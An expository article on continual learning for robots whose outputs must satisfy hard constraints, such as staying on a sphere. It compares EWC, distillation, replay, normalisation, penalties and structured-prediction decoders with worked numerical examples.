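# Keeping Hard Output Constraints While a Model Goes on Learning New Tasks

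## Continual learning and output constraints: the background

A robot arm learns to carry a full cup of coffee across a kitchen, and it must keep the cup upright. Its operator then trains the same neural network to wipe the table, a task in which the hand may tilt in any direction. Afterwards the arm still brings the cup to the right place, but tilts it on the way and spills the coffee. A test that checks only where the cup ends up would show no loss, even though the arm now breaks a constraint it kept before.

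Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without full access to the data of earlier ones. Most research on it deals with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks sharply reduces performance on earlier ones. Keeping the cup upright is a constraint on the robot's outputs, and either the constraint or task performance can fail without the other. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the outputs meet the constraint at all, whether they still meet it after further training, and whether the robot still performs the old task well.

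Forgetting comes from the way networks learn. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, to reduce a loss, which measures error on the current data. That loss does not include error on the earlier task, so the weights tend to drift away from the values that suited it. The effects of these many small changes on old tasks do not cancel out. Some researchers in the 1980s thought they might, and so expected the damage to be mild, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. The network is large enough for both tasks, since it can learn them together if training mixes their data.

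Retraining on everything is thus the obvious remedy, and companies often do it despite the expense. But it requires the old data, which may be proprietary, too large to keep, or never recorded. Freezing the weights would also prevent forgetting, but the network could learn nothing new. Continual learning methods try to limit forgetting while still updating the weights for new tasks, without retraining on all the old data.

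### Protections against forgetting

One family of methods penalises changes to the weights. Its classic member is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Large networks have many settings of the weights that perform equally well, so a good solution for a new task B probably exists near the solution for the old task A. To find it, EWC minimises

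$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\theta_i$ for one of them. $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ when training on task A ended. $\lambda$ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one, and $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ was for task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight. A shift of 0.1 in a weight with $F_i = 10$ adds the same penalty as a shift of 1 in a weight with $F_i = 0.1$.

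The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal element of the Fisher information matrix, which van de Ven (2025) defines in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* as

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] \quad \text{at } \theta = \theta^{\text{old}}$$

To compute the Fisher information for weight $i$, EWC takes an input $x$ from task A and draws an output $y$ from the trained network's probabilities. It then measures how steeply the log-probability of $y$ changes with weight $i$, squares that slope, and averages over many draws. Near a minimum of the loss, this average equals the curvature of the loss, so the penalty approximates how much the error on task A would rise. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.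 EWC keeps only the diagonal, which treats the weights as independent.

EWC is ten years old and remains a common baseline, though its importance estimates have known faults. It bases a weight's importance on the squared slope of the loss, and in a classifier's last layer that slope is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. When the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the squared gap is only 0.0001. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that EWC therefore underrates important weights when the network is confident and correct. Even with better estimates, weights close to the old ones can produce outputs outside the permitted set, as *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) points out.

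Distillation protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) run the old network on the new task's images and record its outputs for the old tasks. They then train on the new task with an extra loss term that grows as the current outputs depart from the recorded ones. Before comparing the two sets of probabilities, they soften both by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives the less likely outputs more influence. The method needs no old data, but it compares old and new behaviour only on inputs from the new task, which may represent the old task badly. For example, when a robot arm is learning to wipe a table, the training data may include no inputs in which it holds a cup.

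Replay mixes old data into the new training. The system stores earlier examples, or trains a second model to generate imitations of them, and minimises the sum of the losses on current and replayed data. Van de Ven and colleagues judge it perhaps the most widely used approach. Its drawbacks are storage and computing time. Small samples can be enough, since keeping a skill usually takes less training than acquiring it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that strong pretraining with a little replay may make more complex algorithms unnecessary for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Some systems combine replay with distillation by storing old inputs and labelling them with the old network's outputs.

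All of these methods add a term to the loss that penalises departures from old behaviour but does not rule any out. This term measures error or distance and does not check whether an output is permitted. How much this matters depends on the kind of constraint.

### Kinds of constraint

A constraint separates permitted outputs from forbidden ones. Any forbidden output violates the constraint, even if the robot still performs the task well. Four distinctions matter for a robot that keeps learning.

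**Equality or inequality.** An equality constraint requires a quantity to take an exact value. For arms that carry cups, *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2025) keeps the cups upright by requiring a chosen axis of the hand to equal the vertical direction, (0, 0, 1), throughout the motion. An inequality constraint keeps a quantity on one side of a bound, such as a joint's speed below its maximum. Many tasks involve both. In an example from *RMRRT* (2026), three arms carry a chair together. The arms and the chair must remain a closed chain (equality), and the arms must avoid collisions (inequality).

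Small changes usually break equality constraints more easily than inequalities. Inequalities usually allow a region with an interior, so an output well inside it stays inside after a slight change. An equality restricts outputs to a surface, and a slight change in almost any direction moves them off it. Because retraining changes every output a little, a network that has only learned an equality from examples is likely to violate it sooner than an inequality, such as a speed limit, that it satisfied with room to spare.

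A hard constraint allows no violation. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write it in *Safe Learning in Robotics* as $c(x_k, u_k) \le 0$ at every time step $k$, where $x_k$ is the robot's state, $u_k$ is the command it receives, and $c$ is a function that is positive when the constraint is violated. They also allow for random disturbances. A weaker guarantee requires the inequality to hold only with some probability, say 99%. A soft constraint discourages violations through a penalty or a limit on their average, so single violations can occur. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot, for which a cap on the number of crashes per run would be soft, while a rule that it must never hit a pedestrian is hard.

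*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that methods that enforce hard constraints need an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings and tend to be overcautious. It describes hard constraints as appropriate where a single violation is catastrophic, and soft constraints as good enough for exploration in simulation, for preferences, and for errors that the robot can recover from, such as moving slightly too fast.

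An output constraint may apply to every task or only to one. In *RAMP* (2023), a robot arm clearing a table must keep one axis of its gripper vertical while it carries leftovers to the bin, or the food falls out. The limits on its joint speeds apply whatever it carries. During continual learning, a shared limit appears in the data for every task. The rule about leftovers is missing from the data for later tasks, and a later task may even require the opposite, as when wiping calls for a tilted gripper. An engineer can build a shared constraint into the model once, but a task-specific constraint also requires a way to tell which task the robot is performing.

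A constraint may have to hold only after training, or during training as well. A robot arm that trains in simulation can break its limits without harm, as long as its finished policy (the rule it uses to choose its next action) keeps them. An arm that learns on real hardware can damage itself or injure someone on its first bad attempt. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications where the constraint must hold throughout learning. The distinction nearly disappears for a robot that keeps learning after deployment, because its training never ends.

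### Spheres, orientations and curved sets

Equality constraints often confine outputs to a manifold, a smooth curved set that looks flat close up. For example, if the tip of a robot arm must stay exactly one metre from a fixed point, it can move only on the surface of a sphere. That surface is two-dimensional, although the tip's position has three coordinates. Each point on a manifold has a tangent space, the flat space that approximates the manifold near that point, much as a town map approximates a patch of the globe.

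Orientations form a manifold too. Robots commonly represent the orientation of the hand by a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to one. A rotation by angle $\alpha$ about a unit-length axis $a$ is written as $(\cos\frac{\alpha}{2},\, a\sin\frac{\alpha}{2})$. All such quaternions together form a sphere in four-dimensional space, so keeping the cup upright is the same kind of problem as keeping the tip on its sphere. Ordinary averaging breaks the length condition, because the average of two different unit quaternions has a length below one. Rescaling the result restores the length, but Daab, Jaquier and colleagues (2023) warn in *Incremental Learning of Full-Pose Via-Point Movement Primitives on Riemannian Manifolds* that such normalisation makes learned models inaccurate.

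Geometry offers a cleaner way to move between the curved set and its flat approximations. For two points $x$ and $y$ on a unit sphere of any dimension, Calinon (2019) gives these formulas in *Gaussians on Riemannian Manifolds*:

$$d(x,y) = \arccos(x \cdot y)$$

$$\mathrm{Log}_x(y) = d(x,y)\, \frac{y - (x \cdot y)\,x}{\lVert y - (x \cdot y)\,x \rVert}$$

$$\mathrm{Exp}_x(u) = x \cos\lVert u \rVert + \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert} \sin\lVert u \rVert$$

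The geodesic distance $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface. The logarithmic map takes $y$ to a vector in the tangent space at $x$. It removes the part of $y$ that points along $x$, which leaves the direction of travel, and then scales the result to length $d$. The exponential map reverses this by starting at $x$ and following the surface in the direction of the tangent vector $u$ for a distance of $\lVert u \rVert$.

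For $x = (1, 0, 0)$ and $y = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the product $x \cdot y$ is 0.6, so the geodesic distance is $\arccos 0.6 \approx 0.927$. The straight line through the interior is slightly shorter, at about 0.894. The logarithmic map gives $u \approx (0, 0.927, 0)$, and the exponential map takes $u$ back to $y$. Applying the exponential map to half of $u$, $(0, 0.464, 0)$, gives the midpoint of the path, about $(0.894, 0.447, 0)$. The squares of its coordinates add up to one, so the midpoint is also on the sphere.

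The exponential map returns a point of length one for every tangent vector, because a tangent vector is always perpendicular to $x$ and $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$. (For the zero vector it returns $x$.) A network can therefore compute in the flat tangent space, where the usual methods work, and apply the exponential map as the last step. Its outputs can still be wrong for the task, but they lie on the sphere for every value of the weights, a property known as constraint by construction.

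The logarithmic map at $x$ has no unique value for the point opposite $x$, because equally short paths lead there in every direction. This case arises in practice with quaternions because $q$ and $-q$ represent the same rotation, but the formula puts them at the maximum distance from each other. One published remedy changes the arccosine so that opposite quaternions have distance zero, but this makes the map jump where $x \cdot y$ passes through zero. *The Art of Imitation* (2024) keeps the standard formula and instead flips signs in the recorded data until successive quaternions are close together.

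### Limits on expected cost

Collision, speed and torque limits are inequalities, and for these, work on reinforcement learning usually starts from a different formulation. In reinforcement learning a policy improves by trial and error. At each step $h$ the robot is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r(s_h, a_h)$. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s_h, a_h)$ for unsafe behaviour and a limit $\xi$ on its expected total. In the version that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is, with a single discount factor for simplicity,

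$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h r(s_h, a_h)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h c(s_h, a_h)\right] \le \xi$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $H$ the length of a run, and $\gamma$ a factor that makes later steps count for less. The formulation is popular partly for convenience. Cost and reward have the same form, so a training method can subtract the cost, times some multiplier, from the reward and otherwise proceed as usual.

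The limit applies to the expected total cost, not to each step. Suppose every step with a joint beyond its range has a cost of 1, later steps count in full, and $\xi$ is 5. A policy that overextends the joint for fifty steps in one run out of ten, and never in the others, has an average cost of 5 and satisfies the constraint. The constraint is therefore soft in the sense used above, and Brunke and colleagues place limits of this type on the lowest of their three levels of safety. Wachi and colleagues also describe a much stricter problem, in which the cost must stay below a threshold at every step with probability one. Studies that adopt this stricter requirement often apply it during learning too.

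Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) extend the constrained process to a sequence of tasks, each with its own costs and limits, in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. While the policy learns the current task, its expected reward on every earlier task may fall only slightly below the best it reached there, and its expected cost must stay within the limits of all tasks so far. They choose soft constraints because under hard ones any forgetting of safe behaviour would be a safety failure. Their definition keeps reward and cost separate, so a policy can satisfy either condition without the other. For example, a robot arm that no longer moves meets the cost condition because it spills no coffee, but fails the reward condition because it has lost the skill of carrying it.

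## Trajectories on a sphere: why Euclidean losses break constraints

Mitchell and colleagues use the example of a robot arm whose end point must stay on the surface of a sphere, for instance to avoid collisions. A network learns the arm's path from demonstrations and outputs positions in three coordinates. Almost every combination of three numbers is off the surface. Continual learning methods try to keep new outputs close to old ones, on the assumption that close outputs remain valid, but a point close to a valid one can still be off the surface.

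The paper argues from this example and reports no experiment on it, but simple arithmetic shows how the failure happens. Suppose the sphere has radius one and is centred on the origin. For scale, a safety sphere around an obstacle might have a radius of 0.5 m, with any point inside it being too close.

### What squared error leaves out

Suppose two demonstrations share the same input, but one person moved the arm to (1, 0, 0) and the other to (0, 1, 0). A network with one output per input cannot match both. The output with the lowest mean squared error is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has length $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$. Scaled to the 0.5 m sphere, that point is 0.146 m below the surface, although both demonstrations were safe. The valid point halfway between them, (0.707, 0.707, 0), has a mean squared error of 0.586, against 0.5 for the average. More data or a larger network would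 not help, because the invalid average is what minimizes the training loss.

Squared error also fails to separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. For the target (1, 0, 0), the predictions (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.995, 0.0999, 0) both have a squared error of 0.01. On the 0.5 m sphere, (0.9, 0, 0) is 5 cm below the surface, while (0.995, 0.0999, 0) is on the surface and about 5 cm to one side of the target. In general, for a target $y$ on the unit sphere and a prediction of length $r$ in the direction of the unit vector $u$,

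$$\lVert r u - y \rVert^2 = (1-r)^2 + r\,\lVert u - y \rVert^2$$

The term $(1-r)^2$ is the squared distance from the sphere, and the other term is the error in direction. Training reduces their sum, so a low loss limits the violation but does not remove it.

*Geometry-Preserving Neural Architectures on Manifolds with Boundary* (Elamvazhuthi, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a single task, training networks to predict where a flow along the surface of the unit sphere would carry a point. Every training target was on the sphere, yet an ordinary network's test outputs were on average 0.024 away from it, or 12 mm on the 0.5 m sphere. The outcome can be worse with orientations. *Riemann²* (2025) reports that two models built for flat spaces could not generate motions for a robot arm at all, because their outputs were not valid orientations. A network can therefore break an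 equality constraint before any continual learning begins.

### Weights close to the old optimum

Mitchell and colleagues accept that a network's outputs may be valid at the old task's optimum, but argue that weights that are only close to it by EWC's measure will probably produce invalid outputs. They call this clearly unacceptable when the constraint exists for safety, and say a method should maintain the constraint throughout further training.

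A network with only two weights makes the argument concrete. Let its output simply be the two weights, $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$, and let the valid outputs be the points of the unit circle. The old task's optimum is (1, 0) and the new task's optimum is (0, 1). With squared error as the loss, the Fisher matrix is the identity, so both weights have importance 1. EWC minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta - (0,1) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - (1,0) \rVert^2$$

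and the solution is

$$\theta = \frac{(\lambda,\, 1)}{\lambda + 1}, \qquad \lVert \theta \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1}}{\lambda + 1}$$

The output is inside the circle at every finite penalty strength $\lambda > 0$, because $\lambda^2 + 1$ is smaller than $(\lambda+1)^2$.

Suppose instead that the network has a single weight, an angle $\varphi$, and outputs $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. The optimum is 0° for the old task and 90° for the new one. If the loss is half the squared difference in angle, EWC's solution is $90°/(\lambda+1)$. The table compares the two designs.

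| EWC strength $\lambda$ | Output, weights as coordinates | Length | Depth inside a 0.5 m circle | Angle, weight as angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 146 mm | 45° |
| 9 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.906 | 47 mm | 9° |
| 99 | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.990 | 5 mm | 0.9° |

At $\lambda = 9$, the output of the network whose weight is an angle has moved 9° from the old target, about 79 mm along the circle of radius 0.5 m. This is slight forgetting, but the output is still valid. The output of the network whose weights are coordinates is 47 mm inside the circle. Raising $\lambda$ to 99 reduces this violation to 5 mm, but the output then hardly moves towards the new target.

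In this example, EWC causes the violation. Without a penalty, the output would move to (0, 1), which is valid, but the network would forget the old task. With frozen weights, the output would stay at (1, 0), which is also valid, but the network would learn nothing. EWC's compromise lies on the straight line between these two points, so the output falls inside the circle and breaks the constraint. Better importance estimates would not prevent this, because the penalty already matches the old task's loss exactly.

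A Euclidean loss leads to violations when the network's outputs can fall outside the valid set, so the problem is less the loss than what the network can output. When the network whose weight is an angle is trained on squared error, $\lambda = 9$ gives about 6.3° instead of 9°, but the output is still on the circle. *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations* (2025) even recommends a straight-line distance between rotation matrices for imitation learning, in which a robot learns from demonstrations.

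Real networks have many more weights than this one, and their tasks usually come with different inputs, so some settings of the weights may work for both tasks without violating the constraint. But EWC's penalty doesn't favour those settings over equally close ones that violate it.

### Linear violation, quadratic penalty

The same weakness appears in larger networks when the weights move only slightly. Let the old weights $\theta^{\text{old}}$ give a valid output $y$ for some input, and let $\delta$ be the change in the weights. Write $J$ for the matrix that lists how fast each output coordinate changes with each weight. For small changes,

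$$\text{change in length} \approx y \cdot J\delta, \qquad \text{EWC penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$$

The change in length, and so the violation, can grow in proportion to $\delta$, while the penalty grows with its square. In the two-weight network with $\lambda = 9$, moving 0.1 straight towards the centre causes a violation of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.045. Moving a tenth as far causes a tenth of the violation, 0.01, but only a hundredth of the penalty, 0.00045. (A move along the circle's tangent does less harm, because the violation then also grows with the square.)

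The penalty has zero slope at the old weights, so even a weak gradient from the new task will shift them. The smaller move raises the old task's loss by only 0.00005, although it puts the arm 5 mm too deep on the 0.5 m sphere. An engineer who monitors only task error could easily miss a violation of that size.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives EWC's penalty in another way, from the requirement that training on a new task leave the loss on each old example unchanged. A first-order approximation of this requirement gives the quadratic penalty of common EWC implementations, which use the recorded correct outputs, whereas the Fisher information proper uses outputs drawn from the network. This penalty weights each example by the squared slope of its loss, so an example that the network fits perfectly adds nothing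 to it. In the two-weight network, this version of EWC would give no protection, because the old output is exactly right. Wiest's corrected version removes the weighting and is 2.00 percentage points more accurate than EWC on the image-classification dataset ImageNet-R. The experiments do not test whether outputs meet a constraint.

Wiest's derivation lets an engineer choose what to preserve, and an obvious choice for the arm is the length of the output. In the two-weight network, this gives a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, because near (1, 0) only $\theta_1$ affects the length. Minimising it together with the new task's loss at $\lambda = 9$ gives (0.9, 1), which has length 1.345 and is 17 cm outside the 0.5 m circle. The approximation replaces the circle with its tangent line at (1, 0), and the output moves along that line. Wiest notes that the construction is exact for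 the first-order approximation but does not enforce the original nonlinear constraint, so choosing the right quantity to preserve is not enough to keep the output on the circle if the weights move far.

### Distillation and replay

Distillation compares outputs directly, which might seem to avoid the trouble with weights. Mitchell and colleagues write its loss, for a system that keeps a memory of old inputs, as

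$$\sum_n D_{\text{KL}}(T_n \,\Vert\, P_n(\theta)) + \lambda \sum_b D_{\text{KL}}(T_b \,\Vert\, P_b(\theta))$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. $T_n$ is the correct answer for a new example $n$, $T_b$ is the old network's recorded prediction for a stored input $b$, and $P(\theta)$ is the current network's prediction.

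A robot's outputs are positions, so a natural choice for each distribution is a Gaussian centred on the position, with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the distillation loss is again a squared error. If the old network outputs (1, 0) for some input and the new target for that input is (0, 1), distillation converges to $(\lambda, 1)/(\lambda+1)$, the same invalid point as EWC.

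Repeated distillation can also carry a constraint violation from one task to the next. If the network outputs the invalid point (0.9, 0.1) after the second task, the system records that output as the behaviour to preserve during the third. Replaying the original demonstrations avoids this problem because the stored positions are valid.

Replay also has the averaging problem. If nine old examples and one new one share an input, squared error is lowest at (0.9, 0.1), the same point as before. Adding an input that identifies the task removes this conflict, and a large enough network can then fit both targets. But replay does not constrain the output between stored examples. If two neighbouring examples are 20° apart on the 0.5 m sphere and the network interpolates between them in a straight line, the arm is 7.6 mm too deep at the halfway point. With examples 10° apart, it is 1.9 mm too deep.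 A small memory may therefore hold enough examples to retain the skill but too few to maintain the constraint.

The choice of coordinates also matters. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a network may output joint angles while the task depends on the hand's position. In a straight one-metre arm, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves the hand by 17 mm, while the same error in a joint 10 cm from the tip moves it by less than 2 mm. A distillation loss on the angles weights both errors equally. Mitchell and colleagues suggest converting the angles to hand positions before comparing them, which makes the comparison more relevant to the task but still does not confine the hand to the sphere.

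### Normalising the output

Engineers have several ways to keep a network's outputs valid when they train it on a single task. For a sphere, the simplest is to divide each output by its length, which gives the nearest point on the sphere. This turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.994, 0.110), a valid point about 6.3° from the old target.

Elamvazhuthi and colleagues prove that such a projection at most doubles the error. If an output is within $\varepsilon$ of a valid target, the nearest valid point is also within $\varepsilon$ of the output, so the projected output is within $2\varepsilon$ of the target. The proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be small enough for the nearest point to be unique, which for a unit sphere means below one. In their sphere experiment, normalisation raised the test error by only about 1%, from 0.00497 to 0.00503, and cut the average distance from the sphere from 0.024 to about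 0.00000002, which is rounding error.

On rotation matrices, projection raised their test error from 0.110 to 0.252. This gives some support to Daab and colleagues' warning that normalisation makes models less accurate, though the comparison makes the unconstrained network look somewhat better than it is. An average of valid outputs can have a lower squared error than any valid output, as in the two demonstrations above, but a robot cannot use a matrix that is not a rotation.

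The exponential map also puts every output on the sphere, but its error depends on the base point. With one fixed base point, the test error was 0.216, about forty times that of normalisation. Elamvazhuthi and colleagues trace this kind of failure to topology. A continuous network followed by an exponential map at a fixed point cannot closely approximate every continuous function on a sphere. Even for the identity function, the worst error is $\pi$, the distance to the opposite side of the sphere. Their networks that applied the map repeatedly, each time from the current point, had an error of 0.00886.

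In continual learning, normalisation enforces the constraint without needing old data. The constraint holds by construction unless the output is exactly zero, so later training cannot undo it, but the model can still forget the old task. Normalisation is also unstable near zero, where the output can end up when old and new targets pull it in opposite directions. For example, the equally weighted average of the targets (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) is the centre of the sphere, which has no single nearest point on the surface. A tiny change in the weights then moves the normalised output from one side to the other. Both positions are valid, but a straight movement between them would go through the obstacle.

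Correcting outputs only after training may also give worse results than training with the correction in place, as Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *CAffNet*. They build the correction into the network as a trainable layer, for linear constraints that may change with the input. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved constraints that have no simple projection formula by adjusting the output in repeated small steps. Each step uses a new linear approximation of the constraint, which avoids the failure of the single tangent line above. Under certain regularity conditions, the steps bring the output as close to the valid set as the user wants. A robot that learns a sequence of tasks could use either kind of layer, provided the system always knows which constraint applies.

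### Penalising violations

Another common remedy adds the violation itself to the training loss. For the sphere, the extra term could be $\frac{\mu}{2}(\lVert f(x) \rVert - 1)^2$, where $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Add this term to the two-weight example with $\lambda = 1$. The output's direction stays halfway between the targets, and its length becomes

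$$\frac{\sqrt{2} + \mu}{2 + \mu}$$

With $\mu = 10$ the length is 0.951, or 24 mm inside the 0.5 m circle, and with $\mu = 100$ it is 0.994, or 3 mm inside. The violation shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero, so the constraint remains soft.

Signorelli and Lombardi (2025), in *Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation*, add that any guarantee from such penalties covers only the training data. They tested this on networks whose outputs had to stay inside a 768-dimensional ball, training on inputs between −0.8 and 0.8 and testing on inputs between −1 and 1. An ordinary network kept 34% of its test outputs inside the ball, compared with 91% when a penalty was added and 100% with projection.

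Signorelli and Lombardi's own method also reached 100%. Its network outputs a direction and a fraction between zero and one that sets how far to go from the centre towards the boundary, so the result cannot lie outside the ball. Its mean squared error was 0.010, the lowest of the four, compared with 0.068 for the penalty and 0.050 for projection. In a second set of tests on real time series, its error was about the same as with the ordinary network and with projection.

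The arm's sphere is an equality constraint, which is harder to meet with a penalty than the ball's inequality constraint. In continual learning, old inputs also disappear from the training data. On those inputs, the network then resembles Signorelli and Lombardi's networks outside their training range, except that its weights keep changing. To keep applying the penalty where the old task needs it, the system would need old inputs or good imitations of them, but not the old outputs, because it can check whether a position is on the sphere without knowing the correct position.

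### Encoding and decoding

A more general remedy is to encode the valid outputs as vectors in a flat space, learn there, and decode each prediction into a valid output. Mitchell and colleagues credit this approach to *Predicting Structured Data*, a 2007 book by Bakır and colleagues.

For a sphere, the logarithmic map at a chosen point can serve as the encoder and the exponential map as the decoder. But the tangent space at that point is flat, so it distorts distances. On a unit sphere, two points on the equator 90° apart are 1.571 apart, but in the tangent space at the north pole they are 2.221 apart, or 41% more. According to *Orientation Learning and Adaptation towards Simultaneous Incorporation of Multiple Local Constraints* (2025), such approximations can severely harm learning even on simple curved sets.

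The encoder and decoder must stay fixed while the model learns new tasks. If later training changed the decoder, its outputs might no longer be valid. With a fixed decoder, EWC, distillation or replay could operate on the encoded values, because an average of encoded values still decodes to a valid output. The distortion would then affect which parts of the old task the network forgets.

### Surrogate losses that search only the valid set

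Ciliberto, Rosasco and Rudi (2020), in *A General Framework for Consistent Structured Prediction with Implicit Loss Embeddings*, found a way to do this without computing the encoding. They assume that the loss $\Delta(z, y)$, for a candidate output $z$ and a correct output $y$, equals an inner product $\langle \psi(z), \phi(y) \rangle$ of two encoded vectors. Regression in the encoded space predicts a weighted sum of the encoded training outputs, $\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi(y_i)$. The inner product of $\psi(z)$ with this sum is $\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\Delta(z, y_i)$, so the encoded vectors drop out of the calculation. The prediction for an input $x$ is

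$$\hat f(x) = \arg\min_{z \in M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x)\, \Delta(z, y_i)$$

where $M$ is the set of valid outputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the training outputs. The weight $\alpha_i(x)$ expresses how relevant training example $i$ is to the input. The decoder looks for the valid output with the lowest weighted loss.

Suppose $\Delta$ is the squared geodesic distance and the two demonstrations, at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each have weight 0.5. The decoder then returns (0.707, 0.707, 0). It searches only $M$, so it cannot return (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is not in $M$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it returns the point 9° from (1, 0, 0), the same compromise as the network whose weight is an angle.

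*Manifold Structured Prediction* (Rudi, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2018) proved that squared geodesic distance meets the inner-product assumption on regions where exactly one shortest path joins any two points. A cap smaller than a hemisphere qualifies, but a whole sphere does not, because many shortest paths join opposite points. The paper's guarantee that predictions improve with more data depends on this condition, but the output is valid even without it because the decoder considers only points of $M$.

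*A Structured Prediction Approach for Robot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Batzianoulis and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a real robot arm that polished an exercise ball of 0.3 m radius. A person guided the arm over the ball four times, and the system learned the path. To compute each position, the system starts from a point on the sphere, takes a small step in the tangent space that lowers the weighted loss, returns to the sphere, and repeats. Each step ends on the sphere, so the search gives a valid position even if it stops early. According to the paper, this search makes the method too slow to run while the arm moves.

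The arm reproduced the movement and passed through new user-specified points, but it sometimes pressed slightly into the ball or lost contact. Duan and colleagues suggest this happened because the ball's position and size were measured with some error and the arm did not follow the commanded path exactly. A hard constraint on a model's outputs does not guarantee that the hardware's actual motion will satisfy it.

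### Do the decoder's weights need old data?

In the standard version they do. The weights come from

$$\alpha(x) = (K + n\rho I)^{-1} k_x$$

where $K$ is an $n \times n$ table of the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $k_x$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each of them, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\rho$ is a constant that prevents overfitting. The decoding formula also uses every training output $y_i$. Duan and colleagues describe their method as memory-based and warn that large datasets are a problem for it. To make the arm pass through a new point, they add the point to the stored data with extra weight and compute $\alpha$ again. Used on a sequence of tasks, this would amount to replay of everything. If the system deleted the old examples, its outputs would still be on the sphere, but it would have lost the old movement.

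Some versions can do with less. When the encoded outputs have a fixed, finite number of coordinates and the inputs have fixed features, Rudi and colleagues write the regression solution as

$$\hat W = (X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1} X^\top \phi(Y)$$

where the rows of $X$ are the input features and the rows of $\phi(Y)$ are the encoded outputs. Both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top \phi(Y)$ are sums over the training examples. A system can add each new task to the two sums, discard the data, and still obtain the same $\hat W$ as if it had trained on all the tasks together.

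On a sphere, this works with squared straight-line distance as the loss. For points of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\,z \cdot y$, so three coordinates are enough to encode an output, apart from a constant. The decoder then normalises the weighted sum of targets, provided that sum is not zero. With 100 input features, the two sums take 10,300 numbers, however many demonstrations the robot has seen. Squared geodesic distance generally has no such finite encoding, so using it would require keeping the old outputs or making a further approximation. Ciliberto and colleagues also describe random features, a fixed set of randomly chosen functions of the input that approximate the similarity table. These would extend the idea to more complicated movements.

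The saving depends on the features staying fixed. A deep network learns its features, and when they change, sums computed with the old features no longer match the new ones. If a deep network predicts the encoded output, the decoder still keeps the output valid without stored data, but the network can forget the old task. It would then need EWC, distillation or replay, though only to preserve performance.

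Mitchell and colleagues expect that surrogate losses may allow all three methods to work with constrained outputs, but say this "must be demonstrated". No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Among the closest work, *Continual Learning as Shared-Manifold Continuation Under Compatible Shift* (2026) tries to preserve the geometry of a network's internal representations and trains with a classification loss, so it does not test whether outputs stay in a valid set. The projection layers and alternative coordinates described above come from experiments on single tasks. Daab and colleagues learn movements incrementally on manifolds, but they build up a library of separate movements.

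A direct test would be to train the same network on several movements over the sphere, with and without the decoder, and measure distance from the sphere separately from error on the old movements. With the decoder, the distance should be zero up to rounding, whichever method the network uses to protect the old movements. The open question is how well EWC, distillation and replay preserve those movements when these methods measure change in the encoded space.

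## A library of hand movements learned one demonstration at a time

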